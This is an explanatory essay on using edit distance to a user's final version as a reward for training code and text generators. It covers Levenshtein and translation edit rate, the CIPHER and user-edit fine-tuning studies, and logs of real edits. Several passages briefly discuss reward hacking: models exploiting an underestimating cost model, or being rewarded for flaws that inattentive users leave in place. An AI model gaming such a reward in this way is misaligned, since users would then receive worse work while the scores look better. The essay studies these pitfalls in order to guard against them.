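# Edit distance to the user's final version as a reward signal for code and text generation

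## What is measured when a draft is compared with the version the user kept?

People often edit what an AI assistant writes before they use it. A user might cut the greeting from a drafted email and correct a date before sending it. A programmer might rename a variable and fix a condition in a generated function before committing it to a project. The assistant's log can then contain the request with any accompanying context, the draft, and the version the user kept. Edit distance measures how much the draft differs from the kept version. A developer can use this number as a reward signal to train the assistant's language model to write drafts that need fewer changes.

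*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) formalises this situation as a protocol for an assistant that summarises documents and composes emails. In each round, the user supplies a context, which may include the text on the screen and a calendar as well as the prompt. The model responds, the user edits the response, and the model receives a penalty equal to the edit distance. The aim is to minimise the total penalty over all rounds. Although the protocol describes ordinary use, the "user" in the experiments was GPT-4, instructed to edit according to hidden preferences such as bullet points for a Wikipedia page.

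*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three texts and explains why they appeal to developers. Developers usually collect feedback by paying annotators to compare pairs of responses and then checking the annotators' work. Users edit for free, and they care about the result because they need the email or the code themselves.

The log has to record the kept version at a particular moment. For an email, the natural moment is when the user sends it. Code can keep changing for months, so whoever builds the log has to choose a moment, such as the commit or a fixed delay after the programmer accepts the draft.

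### From a cost to a reward

A reward is a number that is higher for outputs the trainer wants more of. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes training on rewards as a loop. The model generates responses to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, which helps keep the language fluent and makes reward hacking (raising the score through behaviour nobody wanted) harder. Edit distance increases as a draft differs more from the user's final version, so a trainer has to reverse it to use it as a reward, for instance by making it negative.

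In a toy experiment from the same paper, Clay and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to produce one particular film quotation, which it initially produced in about 0.5% of samples. Rewarding only the exact quotation raised this to 10%. A graded reward, based on edit distance to the quotation, raised it to nearly 50%, because closer attempts scored higher and the model could learn from them even when they weren't exact.

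The researchers also prepared a version of the model that already knew the quotation. This version, however, ended up less exact under the distance reward than under the all-or-nothing reward. They guess that the distance reward for an exact match was too little higher than for a near match.

The quotation was also a fixed target, chosen before training began. But a user makes the kept version from the draft, so a different draft might well have led to a different kept version.

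### Counting the edits

The most common edit distance is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of single units that turns one sequence into another. The unit may be a character, a word or a token (a word, word fragment or punctuation mark that a language model handles as one piece). Vladimir Levenshtein introduced the measure in a 1965 paper in Russian on error-correcting codes, which was translated into English in 1966 (NIST's online dictionary of algorithms lists both).

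To compute it, let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i units of the draft and the first j units of the kept version. Turning i units into nothing takes i deletions, and building j units from nothing takes j insertions. Every other value follows from its neighbours:

```
D(i, 0) = i
D(0, j) = j

D(i, j) = the smallest of:
    D(i-1, j) + 1      delete unit i of the draft
    D(i, j-1) + 1      insert unit j of the kept version
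    D(i-1, j-1) + s    s = 0 if the two units match,
                       s = 1 if one replaces the other
```

Suppose the draft is "please send report Monday" and the user sends "please send the report Friday". With words as units, the recurrence fills this grid, with the draft running down the side and the kept version along the top:

| | (nothing) | please | send | the | report | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
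| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| please | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| send | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| report | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Monday | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The distance is the number in the bottom right corner, 2. The path with the lowest total starts at the top left and moves diagonally through the matches on "please" and "send", which add nothing. It then moves right to insert "the", which adds 1, continues diagonally through the match on "report", and ends by substituting "Friday" for "Monday", which adds another 1.

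If only insertions and deletions are allowed, replacing "Monday" with "Friday" takes two steps, a deletion and an insertion. The distance becomes 3, although the two messages have not changed.

Programmers regularly encounter this stricter rule in line diffs. *A File Comparison Program* (Miller and Myers, 1985) describes a tool whose only instructions are to insert or delete an entire line. The tool treats each line as a single symbol, so the diff records a one-character change as one deleted line and one added line. Diffstat, a program that tallies diffs, has an option to correct for this double count. According to the Ubuntu manual page, the option merges the insertions and deletions in each chunk to approximate the number of modified lines.

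The distance is a single number, but more than one sequence of edits can produce it. Miller and Myers give the example of turning abcab into cbab, which takes three insertions and deletions. One can delete the first a and the c and then insert a c at the front, or delete the first a and the first b and then insert a b after the c. So a developer who wants to penalize particular words in a draft, and not just score the whole, sometimes has to choose one of several sequences, which may not match the edits the user made.

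The distance is calculated only from the draft and the final version, not from the steps the user took between them. If a user writes a new paragraph and then deletes it, the distance doesn't change. Moving a 40-word paragraph further down a long email takes one cut and one paste, but it can add as many as 80 word edits (40 deletions and 40 insertions).

### Units and divisors

In the email above, the distance is 2 in words and 7 in characters. The character edits are four insertions for "the" and its space, and three substitutions, since "Monday" and "Friday" share their last three letters. If the whole message is on one line, a line diff deletes that line and adds a new one. Relative to the draft's length, the user therefore changed 28% of it in characters, 50% in words and 100% in lines.

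Raw counts grow with the length of the text, which is why people often divide them. Dividing the word distance by the length of the draft gives 2/4 = 0.5, and dividing by the length of the kept version gives 2/5 = 0.4. These two divisors behave differently at the extremes. A user who adds ten words to a four-word draft produces a distance of 2.5 draft lengths. A user who cuts a 40-word draft to ten words produces a distance of 0.75 draft lengths, but of 3 kept lengths. Dividing by the longer of the two texts keeps the result between 0 and 1, because Levenshtein distance can never exceed the longer length. (The divisor also affects how long the drafts of a trained model become, which is a subject of its own.)

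Gao and colleagues use the total Levenshtein distance in tokens as their main measure, without normalizing it, so one long email with 60 token edits counts as much as thirty emails with two edits each. That seems reasonable if the goal is to save the user typing, but less so if the goal is to learn how often a draft was any good. Misra and colleagues also measure distance in tokens, but they note that their mathematics does not depend on the choice of distance.

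The choice of unit matters more for code. Suppose a drafted function has ten lines and 60 tokens. One programmer renames a variable, which occurs once on each of four lines, from `x` to `total`. Another corrects only a wrong comparison sign, changing `<=` to `<`.

| | Rename on four lines | Fix one comparison sign |
|---|---|---|
| Characters edited | 20 | 1 |
| Tokens edited | 4 | 1 |
| Tokens edited, divided by draft length | 0.067 | 0.017 |
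| Lines deleted plus lines added | 8 | 2 |
| Lines left intact | 60% | 90% |

In every row, the rename counts as the larger correction, at four times the size of the fix in tokens and twenty times in characters. Yet the rename doesn't change what the function does, while the wrong comparison sign might make the code charge a customer one time too many. Changing the unit or divisor doesn't solve this, because edit distance counts changes without measuring their importance, unless someone assigns different weights to different edits. Plain Levenshtein distance gives every edit a weight of 1. The email has the same problem on a smaller scale. Adding "the" is a matter of style, whereas leaving "Monday" would have put the report on the wrong day, but each correction adds 1 to the distance.

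Some current rewards combine different units. *CROCODIL* (2026), a paper on training models to edit code, adds one to the number of characters changed and one to the number of lines changed, then multiplies the results. The character count is meant to capture how much text changed, and the line count how many places the change touched. This formula gives the rename a size of 21 × 5 = 105 and the comparison fix a size of 2 × 2 = 4, a ratio of about 26 to 1.

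The divisor in *CROCODIL* is unusual too. The model there edits an existing function, so the changes in question run from the old code to the model's new code, and not from a draft to a kept version. A developer has already made the same improvement by hand, and the size of the developer's own edit serves as the divisor, as an estimate of how much change the task needed. With D_m for the size of the model's edit, D_h for the size of the developer's edit and α for a constant that sets how steep the penalty is, the reward is

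```
R = 1 / (1 + α × D_m / D_h)
```

If α is 1, a model edit as large as the developer's scores 1/2, and one three times as large scores 1/4. Dividing by the size of the developer's edit is sensible because it allows larger edits for larger tasks. But the formula compares only sizes, so two equally large edits in entirely different places get the same score. A trainer therefore needs another reward, such as one for passing tests, to establish whether the new code is right.

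### The precedent in machine translation

Machine translation researchers used this kind of measurement long before chat assistants existed. They borrowed word error rate from speech recognition, where the word-level Levenshtein distance between a system's transcript and a correct one makes sense as a measure because there is more or less one correct transcript. Translation is harder to score this way because, as Way (2018) notes in *Quality expectations of machine translation*, there is no single correct translation.

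Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, proposed two fixes. The first was translation edit rate (TER), the smallest number of edits that turns the system's output into a reference translation, divided by the average number of words in the references. Besides inserting, deleting and substituting words, TER allows a shift, which moves a run of words of any length over any distance and counts as one edit. The relocated 40-word paragraph therefore counts as one edit instead of 80. Finding the best combination of shifts takes too long, so their program repeatedly applies whichever shift most reduces the edit distance, then computes ordinary Levenshtein distance on what remains.

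Their example has the reference "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times" and the output "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". One shift, two substitutions and one insertion turn the output into the reference. Four edits over 13 reference words give a TER of 31%. The output reads well and means the same thing apart from the missing "American", so 31% looks harsh. The score is that high because the reference happens to use somebody else's wording.

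Human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) deals with differences in wording by using a corrected version of the output itself as the reference. A person edits the output until it is fluent and has the right meaning. An output that needs no correction has an HTER of 0, and a bad one scores around 1. This is very nearly the same as comparing a draft with the version the user kept, except that a post-editor (someone who corrects machine output) takes the user's place.

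Snover and colleagues tested HTER on 100 Arabic sentences, each translated by two systems. The average edit rate was 49.6% against four independent reference translations and 33.5% against the targeted corrections, so about a third of the apparent error disappeared when the output was compared with a corrected version of itself. HTER also agreed fairly well with people's ratings of the translations, with a correlation of 0.63, while two human judges correlated with each other at only 0.48. These results concern quality ratings on one small test set and don't show whether HTER matches the effort of real post-editing.

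The researchers coached the HTER editors, four native English speakers working from existing reference translations, to keep the edit rate down. The annotation tool even displayed the minimum number of edits for the correction in progress. Without that incentive, according to the paper, editors do whatever takes the least work, such as copying in one of the original references, and the HTER comes out much higher. Users of an assistant get no such coaching, so distances computed from a usage log may not be comparable to HTER. Someone who dislikes one sentence of a draft may well delete the whole thing and paste in last month's email, and the log will then show a very large distance for a draft that needed only one sentence changed.

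Snover and colleagues also left the length of the corrected version out of the divisor, because annotators could otherwise have lowered their scores by writing long corrections. Dividing the distance by the length of the kept version allows the same manipulation, although ordinary users have little reason to try it.

A trainer wants to know the distance from the draft to the nearest acceptable text, but the log records the distance to the text the user kept. If the kept text is acceptable, the logged distance is at least as large as the one the trainer wants, and may be much larger. The logged distance may be too small if the user kept a faulty text.

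### Two assumptions about the user

Treating edit distance as a reward therefore takes two assumptions, and both are about people.

One assumption is that more edits mean a worse draft. Misra and colleagues adopt it explicitly, reasoning that users edit because the response is deficient and have to edit more when it is more deficient. Translation research gives some reason to doubt this. Way reports that translators often make unnecessary changes to machine output because it is not quite how they would have put it themselves. He cites a 2013 study by de Almeida of translation from English into French and Spanish, in which essential changes (corrections of language errors and mistranslations) made up only about half of all edits. The rest concerned word choice, added words, reordering and punctuation. This is perhaps less of a problem than it sounds for a personal assistant, which is largely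 meant to learn how its user would put things, but one person's taste adds noise to the reward for a model that serves everybody.

The other assumption is that no edits mean a good draft. By definition, the distance is zero exactly when the two texts are identical. To conclude that the draft was good, we must also assume that the user read it, noticed whatever was wrong with it and cared enough to fix it. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that a user may improve a response only partially and leave it far from the best one, so they do not rely on the kept version alone as a model answer.

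Even the coached editors in Snover and colleagues' 2006 study missed errors. Other annotators checked every corrected translation without seeing the system's output, and they changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average, mostly to fix small grammatical errors. These changes raised the average HTER, because the first editors had tended to err in the system's favour. Those editors had no other task and spent several minutes on each sentence, which is more attention than most people give an email.

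## How can a model learn from the edits and their distance?

If a developer accepts those two assumptions for now and has a log of drafts and the versions users kept, the edits can be used to change either the prompt the model receives next time or the model's parameters. Gao and colleagues changed only the prompt, and later researchers have reused their protocol.

In both approaches, the user supplies a context x, the model writes a draft y, and the user edits it into y′ (if the user changes nothing, y′ = y). The cost c is the edit distance between y and y′, and the aim is to keep the total over T rounds low. Gao and colleagues don't separate training from testing, so every round adds to the total and also supplies an edit to learn from. Slow learning therefore means more work for the user, who has to make a hundred edits if the assistant needs that many to pick up a preference.

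### Learning by changing the prompt

Gao and colleagues based their framework, PRELUDE, on the conjecture that all of a user's edits in a given context come from a hidden preference that could be described in a few words. If the model were given this preference, the user would have little left to change. The researchers kept the model's parameters frozen because training a separate model for each user would be expensive and might invalidate the developer's safety tests. Users can also read and correct a preference written in plain words.

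Their algorithm, CIPHER, keeps a growing list of past contexts, each with an inferred preference. In every round it does the following:

1. It turns the new context into a vector and finds the k past contexts with the most similar vectors (the experiments used k = 1 and k = 5).
2. If k is more than 1, a language model condenses the stored preferences into one.
3. The language model writes the draft, with this preference in its prompt.
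4. After the user's edit, CIPHER computes the distance. If it exceeds a threshold, the language model compares the draft with the edited version and writes a short phrase describing the preference that would explain the change. If it doesn't, CIPHER keeps the preference it has just used.
5. CIPHER stores the preference with the new context.

The algorithm has a threshold because a language model would attribute a tiny edit to the user having no particular preference. In fact, the draft needed little editing because the preference used to write it was right. The algorithm uses the distance only to decide whether to learn from a round and to score the result. The language model infers the preference by comparing the draft with the user's final version.

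The test ran for 200 rounds on each task. The documents to summarise came from five sources and the notes for emails from four, and each source had its own hidden preference. For example, a summary of a news article had to suit young children, with short sentences and playful language, while a summary of a film review had to be written as questions and answers. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and also played the user. As the user, it first judged whether each draft met the preference, then edited only the drafts that didn't. The researchers added the judging step because GPT-4 always changed something when they simply told it to edit.

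| Total edit distance over 200 rounds, in tokens | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, inferred from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Five past edits in the prompt as examples (MPNET vectors) | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, k = 5, MPNET vectors | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| CIPHER, k = 5, BERT vectors | 35,811 | 8,391 |
| Oracle: the true preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

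MPNET and BERT are models that turn text into vectors. The best results are a reduction of 32% for summaries and 73% for emails, though they come from different versions of CIPHER. CIPHER closed about 37% of the gap to the oracle on summaries and 78% on emails. Inferring one preference for all documents made summaries worse than not learning at all, probably because a style that suits one source is wrong for the other four.

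Several of the hidden preferences ask for brevity. Raw distance tends to fall as texts shrink, so a lower total might partly reflect shorter drafts. An appendix helps to check this, because Gao and colleagues also divide each distance by the length of the longer text. They do so because a few rounds with very large edits could distort the total. On summaries, this normalised distance fell notably over the rounds for every version of CIPHER they plotted. On emails, they report such a fall only for the MPNET version with k = 5, and not for the BERT version that had the lowest raw total. The appendix shows curves but no values.

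The paper's token counts allow a rough check of whether the user made fewer edits only because the emails got shorter. Without learning, GPT-4 wrote about 400 tokens per email and the simulated user changed about 156 of them. With the BERT version, the user changed about 42. Shorter emails alone would explain that drop only if they had shrunk to about 108 tokens. GPT-4 still wrote 365 tokens per round, including the inferred preferences, which are short phrases. So most of the improvement on emails seems real, at least for this simulated user.

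The source of the improvement is less clear. CIPHER retrieves preferences from similar contexts, and on summaries, 66% to 82% of the retrieved contexts came from the right kind of document. On emails, about 26% did, close to the 25% expected from picking at random among four sources. Yet emails improved far more. Perhaps the inferred preferences were general enough to suit several kinds of email. CIPHER's prompt also asked for a short email in every round, which may have helped when brevity was preferred.

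The phrases CIPHER inferred were partly right. For Reddit posts, the user wanted, among other things, a brief and immersive second-person narrative. After 14 rounds CIPHER had inferred "Concise and coherent storytelling", and by round 102 it had identified the preference for second person. The most common failure occurred when GPT-4 tried to explain an edit. It often missed an aspect, such as "brief", that the edits clearly showed.

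Gao and colleagues also ran two small checks on summaries with people they knew. In the first, seven people compared 15 pairs of texts, and by majority vote they preferred CIPHER's output to that of the method with past edits in the prompt in 73.3% of pairs. Against the oracle, CIPHER won 23.7% (this may be an error, since no whole number of wins out of 15 gives that figure). In the second, three people edited 20 summaries from CIPHER and the oracle without knowing which was which. They changed nothing in 60% of CIPHER's summaries and 76.7% of the oracle's, and the total distance averaged 211 for CIPHER and 98 for the oracle.

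If the 20 summaries were split evenly, the three people edited about 21 tokens per CIPHER summary. GPT-4, playing the user, averaged 165. The sample is very small, and the researchers told the participants which preference to apply, so the edits aren't evidence about their own taste. But the gap suggests that a simulated user rewrites where a person would adjust a phrase, and that the totals in the table overstate how much editing could be saved.

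### One log, three objectives

Misra and colleagues trained the model instead. They assume a log of n rounds, each with a context, a draft by an existing model (the reference model) and the user's edited version. A model trained on this log then writes drafts for new users, who edit them, and the goal is again a low total edit cost.

They point out that such a log contains three kinds of feedback, which researchers usually study separately. The edited text is an example to imitate. The original and edited texts form a preference pair, since the user evidently liked the edited one better. The distance between them is a cost to minimize. Each kind of feedback gives a different training objective. Below, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y in context x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it.

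**Imitation** makes the user's versions as probable as possible:

```
maximise   (1/n) Σ log π(y′_i | x_i)
```

The draft doesn't appear in this formula. Once the user has edited it, imitation discards it.

**Preference** learning uses both texts. Misra and colleagues use a standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose objective is

```
maximise   (1/n) Σ log σ( β·log[ π(y′_i | x_i) / π_ref(y′_i | x_i) ]
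                        − β·log[ π(y_i | x_i) / π_ref(y_i | x_i) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Each ratio compares the probability of a text under the new model with its probability under the reference model. The objective increases when training raises the probability of the edited version relative to that of the draft. The constant β controls how far the new model may move from the reference model.

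Learning from **cost** takes two stages, because the log contains distances only for drafts that the reference model wrote. A new model will write new drafts, and nobody has edited those. So the trainer first fits a cost model f, which predicts the edit distance from a context and a draft, and then trains the writing model to produce drafts with a low predicted cost:

```
f̂ = the f that minimises   (1/n) Σ ( f(x_i, y_i) − c_i )²

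minimise, over drafts y that π writes for the logged contexts,
the average of   f̄(x, y) + β·log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]
```

The second stage uses f̄, a cautious version of f̂. It returns the highest cost predicted by any model that fits the log about as well as f̂ does. Without this caution, training could favour odd drafts whose cost f̂ underestimates, which is a form of reward hacking.

The earlier example shows how much information each objective uses. The draft was "please send report Monday" and the user sent "please send the report Friday". Imitation raises the probability of the Friday message. Preference learning raises it relative to the Monday message. The cost model learns only that a draft like this one needed two word edits, not which words they were. This is much less information, but only the cost model takes the size of an edit into account. Edit distance can be a reward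 in the usual sense only through this objective.

The objectives also treat unedited drafts differently. Imitation uses such a draft as an example to copy, and the cost model records a cost of zero, the best possible. In the preference objective, the two ratios are identical and cancel, so the round contributes a constant, log σ(0), and the model learns nothing from it. This loses useful signal if the draft was good, but it also prevents the model from learning from drafts the user never read.

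### How good does the edit have to be?

Imitation works best when the user's version is close to ideal, but someone who just wants to send an email may not edit it that far. An older theory, presented in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012), requires only that the user's version be better than the system's. One of the paper's examples is a user correcting a machine translation.

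They suppose that a response has some utility U to the user, a number the system never observes. Feedback is α-informative if

```
U(x, y′) − U(x, y)  ≥  α · [ U(x, y*) − U(x, y) ] − ξ
```

where y* is the best possible response, α lies between 0 and 1, and ξ is an allowance for edits that fall short. With α = 0.1 and ξ = 0, every edit must close at least a tenth of the gap between the draft and the best response.

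Their basic algorithm scores each possible response by a weighted sum of its features and shows the user the highest-scoring one. After an edit, it adds the features of the user's version to the weights w and subtracts those of its own:

```
w  ←  w + φ(x, y′) − φ(x, y)
```

Here φ(x, y) is the list of features. If utility really is a weighted sum of these features, with true weights w*, Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that

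```
average gap to the best response after T rounds
      ≤  (average ξ) / α  +  2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)
```

where R is the largest size the feature list can have. The proof is short. The algorithm showed y because its current weights scored y at least as high as y′, so an update can add at most 4R² to the squared length of w. After T rounds the length of w is then at most 2R√T. But each update also moves w towards w* by exactly the utility that the user's edit added. The utility that all the edits add together can therefore be at most 2R‖w*‖√T, which means that the average improvement per edit shrinks towards zero. If each edit closes a fixed fraction of the gap, the gap has to shrink as well.

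So edits that improve the draft only slightly slow the learning but don't prevent it. But if a user leaves a flawed draft unchanged because they didn't read it, they add no utility, and the inequality holds only if ξ is at least α times the whole gap. If this happens in a fixed share of rounds, the average ξ doesn't shrink to zero, and the bound stays above zero no matter how long the system learns.

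Shivaswamy and Joachims checked the basic assumption on data from 16 undergraduates who had each used Google to answer ten questions. They built a "user's version" of each ranking by moving the results a student clicked to the top, and had five people judge how relevant the results were. The user's version was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the two rankings were identical. The data recorded real behaviour, but the group was small, and a click on a search result is a much simpler correction than an edit to a paragraph.

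This theory measures utility, not distance, so a large edit gets no more weight than a small one unless it changes more features. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, came closer to the present problem. They considered experts who can make only small local improvements, and aimed to minimise the expert's effort over time. They found that algorithms of the same kind were quite effective, and proved bounds on the average cost. Gao and colleagues' goal of minimising total edit cost is much the same, with edit distance used as a proxy for effort.

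### The balance assumption

Misra and colleagues need a stronger assumption about users, because they want guarantees for language models, whose outputs nobody can score with a simple weighted sum. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user turns draft y into y′. They assume that, for every pair of texts,

```
q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′)  =  π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)
```

Here π* is the optimal model, which minimizes the expected edit cost plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If π* gives the message about Friday nine times the probability of the message about Monday, users must be nine times as likely to change Monday to Friday as to change Friday to Monday. Another assumption is that, whatever the draft, the user's edit produces the best response with probability at least γ.

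From this it follows that editing pulls texts towards the optimum. If each edited text went to another user of the same kind, and then to another, the distribution of texts would settle at π*. A single pass shrinks the gap by a factor of at least 1 − γ. (The gap here is total variation distance, which is 0 when two models give every text the same probability and 1 when they never write the same text.)

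The assumption also justifies treating edits as preferences. In ordinary preference data, both responses come from a model and an annotator picks one. Here the user wrote one of them, so it isn't obvious that the same method applies. Under the balance assumption, however, the probability that y′ was the edited version and y the draft, given that the log contains the two as a pair, works out to

```
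σ( [ c(x, y) − c(x, y′) ] / β )
```

where c(x, y) is the expected edit cost of y. The reference model's probabilities cancel, and what remains is the form that DPO assumes.

The assumption is hard to believe if taken literally, because many corrections go only one way. People fix typos and wrong dates but rarely introduce them. If users change y to y′ but never change y′ back to y, the equation requires π* to give y zero probability. But π* gives some probability to anything the reference model might write, so a strictly one-way correction violates the assumption. Misra and colleagues present it as a smooth description of behaviour, comparable to the one used in ordinary preference learning, and it may be good enough for that purpose. The "optimal" model is the one whose drafts get edited least, so it isn't penalised for faults that users reliably overlook.

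### When each objective should win

The three theorems say how many logged edits each method needs to come within a chosen error of π*. For all three methods, halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many edits. The differences are elsewhere:

| | Imitation | Preference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error that more edits can't remove | Grows with 1 − γ and with the gap between the reference model and π* | None | None |
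| What makes it need more edits | A larger set of candidate models | Comparisons in the log that say little about the new model's drafts | A reference model that rarely writes what π* would write, or a complicated cost model |
| Depends on the balance assumption | Yes | Yes | No |

Imitation has a leftover error because the model copies the edited texts, which may themselves be far from ideal. Suppose the drafts start at a gap of 0.5 from the optimum. With γ = 0.8, the edited texts are within 0.1 of the optimum, and imitation does well. With γ = 0.1, the guarantee is only 0.45, and collecting more edits doesn't improve it. Training repeatedly does improve it, because users edit the better drafts that each new model produces. Misra and colleagues prove in an appendix that this repeated imitation removes the leftover error over time, with a total shortfall that grows roughly as the square root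 of the number of rounds.

Preference learning avoids the error that imitation leaves behind, and it needs the fewest edits if the log covers the relevant comparisons well. Learning from cost works best when that error is large and the log covers the comparisons poorly, provided that the cost function is simple and the reference model sometimes produces good drafts.

But Misra and colleagues left reinforcement learning on the cost out of their experiments because it was difficult to implement, and they write that computing the cautious cost f̄ is impractical in general. Their experiments therefore provide evidence only about the other two objectives and do not test their theorem about edit distance as a training reward.

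The distance does play a part in one of the methods they tested. Since no objective is best everywhere, they train several models on the log and let a bandit algorithm choose among them once real use begins (a bandit algorithm balances trying out options against using the one that has worked best). In round t it picks the model with the smallest value of

```
(average edit cost so far)  −  κ·√( log t / N )
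```

where N is the number of times it has used that model. The subtracted term is large for a model with few trials, so the algorithm gives it another chance, and as evidence accumulates the observed cost takes over. They set the constant κ to 150, roughly the untrained model's average edit cost, without tuning it. Edit distance here selects a model and trains nothing. That takes far less data, which matters when there are only 200 rounds.

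### What happened with simulated users

The experiments use the same two tasks, with four kinds of document in each. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did the writing, and a larger model, Qwen3 32B, simulated the user. The logs held 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails, depending on the task. To vary γ, Misra and colleagues created two kinds of user. A strong user edits the draft to satisfy every part of the hidden preference. A weak user picks some parts at random each time, say "brief" and "second person narrative", and ignores the rest. Both would be satisfied with the same text, but the weak user moves towards it in small steps. Misra and colleagues trained on logs from one kind of user or the other, and always tested with the strong user.

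The table gives the average edit distance over the 200 test rounds, divided by the length of the draft. "Imitation + preference" is a single model trained on the sum of those two objectives, and the bandit chooses among the three trained models.

| | Summaries, strong user's log | Summaries, weak user's log | Emails, strong user's log | Emails, weak user's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
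| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation + preference | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation behaves as the theory predicts. On summaries it nearly halves the distance when it learns from the strong user, and achieves almost nothing when it learns from the weak one. Preference learning depends less on who did the editing, and on emails it makes no difference at all. But on summaries from the strong user's log, preference learning left the model worse than before, with more edits than the draft had words. No theorem predicts that. (Models trained on preferences also tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of tokens, so the researchers trimmed the repetitions.)

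The predicted advantage of preferences over imitation with a weak user is also uncertain for summaries. The figures are 0.83 and 0.93, but imitation's result varied by 0.19 between runs. When the researchers tested the same models with another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, as the user, the figures were 0.78 and 0.77.

Combining the two objectives gave by far the lowest edit distance on summaries, but on emails from the weak user's log it hardly improved on the untrained model. Misra and colleagues suspect that they weighted the objectives badly, because they chose the weight by how well the model predicted held-out edits rather than by how much editing its drafts needed.

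They recommend the bandit because it had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method in any column. But its gap was 0.159 and the combined objective's was 0.161, which is a tie given that the three runs varied by about 0.04. On emails from the strong user's log, the bandit's average was no better than that of the worst model it could choose from. The bandit uses up rounds trying inferior models, and 200 rounds may be too few to make up for that. It looks better as a safeguard for when the developer doesn't know what kind of users the log came from.

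### Edits by real users

Misra and colleagues leave a human study to future work. Existing logs of real edits don't look much like the simulated ones.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms where human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, and approved, edited or rewrote every message it drafted. They accepted 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. When they did make changes, the most common edit distance was one character, and 17.7% of the edits came to ten characters or fewer. Most of these small edits deleted an emoji or adjusted the style. By contrast, the simulated user in Gao and colleagues' experiment made about 241 token edits per summary when the model wasn't learning.

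With a log like the tutors', preference learning could use only the 926 changed messages. Imitation would mostly train the model on its own output, and a cost model's training targets would be zero in three rounds out of four. The model could still learn from the edits, evidently to use fewer emojis, but it would get much less feedback than in the simulations, where nearly every round might produce a rewrite.

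*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,000 medical encounters in which an AI product drafted part of the note from the conversation between clinician and patient, and the clinician could then edit it. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that nothing in the model's input supports. Such edits are often correct, but the model could not have made them because they rely on information it lacked, which the clinician may have got by examining the patient or talking to a colleague.

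This violates the protocol's assumption that a better model could have written the user's version. If a clinician adds a laboratory result that the model never saw, imitation trains the model to write laboratory results it hasn't seen. Preference learning might well do the same, since the version with the result is the preferred one. The distance also penalizes the model for an omission it could have avoided only by guessing.

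Jeong and colleagues tested imitation on simulated edits, not on the real notes, which aren't public. They took records of 5,821 hospital admissions from a public dataset, had three small language models draft summaries of each stay, and had GPT-5.5 edit the drafts to match what a clinician had written. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits, judged all of them reasonable, and found 21 in line with the clinician's summary (the question didn't apply to the other four).

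Training on the unfiltered edited summaries brought the models' drafts closer to the clinicians' summaries on several measures, but also led the models to add content that the records didn't support. The researchers then split each edit into single-purpose changes and undid those that the input didn't support or that reflected only one clinician's habits. Training on the filtered versions kept much of the improvement, and the drafts stayed largely faithful to the records. Filtering requires reading the texts, because edit distance alone can't distinguish a correction of something the model should have got right from the addition of a fact it had no way of knowing.

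## What happens when closeness to a human's final version is itself the reward?

Edit distance doesn't show why a person changed something, but it takes little computation, so several groups have trained models directly on closeness to a person's final text. How well this works depends on where that text came from. In some experiments the person wrote it without seeing the model's draft, whereas a user of an assistant produces the final version by editing the draft.

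Suppose a programmer wants a function that adds up a list of prices. One correct version uses a loop:

```
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result += p
    return result
```

Another correct version calls Python's built-in function for sums:

```
def total(prices):
    return sum(prices)
```

A third version is the same loop with `=` in place of `+=`, so it wrongly returns the last price instead of the total. The table scores the second and third versions as drafts. To calculate the reward, we divide the Levenshtein distance in tokens by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1. The first column of rewards compares each draft with the correct loop, which another programmer wrote independently. The second column assumes that the user reads the draft and changes it only to fix it if it is wrong.

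| Draft | Reward against an independent reference | Reward against the user's edit of this draft |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with `sum` | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, with a loop | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The wrong function gets a much higher reward than the correct one when both are compared with the independent reference, but a lower reward when each is compared with the user's edited version, because a user has no need to rewrite working code as a loop. Snover and colleagues saw the same effect when they compared translations with corrected versions of those translations. One advantage of an independent reference is that an inattentive user can't spoil it. If the user keeps the wrong loop without reading it, its reward in the second column rises to 1.

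The second kind of comparison requires the user's edit of the draft being scored, and a usage log contains edits only of old drafts, not of the new ones that the model writes during training. Suppose the old model wrote the faulty loop and the user corrected it, so the logged version is also a loop. If the new model answers the same request with `sum` and the trainer measures its distance to the logged version, the new answer scores 0.37. A kept version is in effect an independent reference for every draft except the one it came from, and it probably still resembles that old draft.

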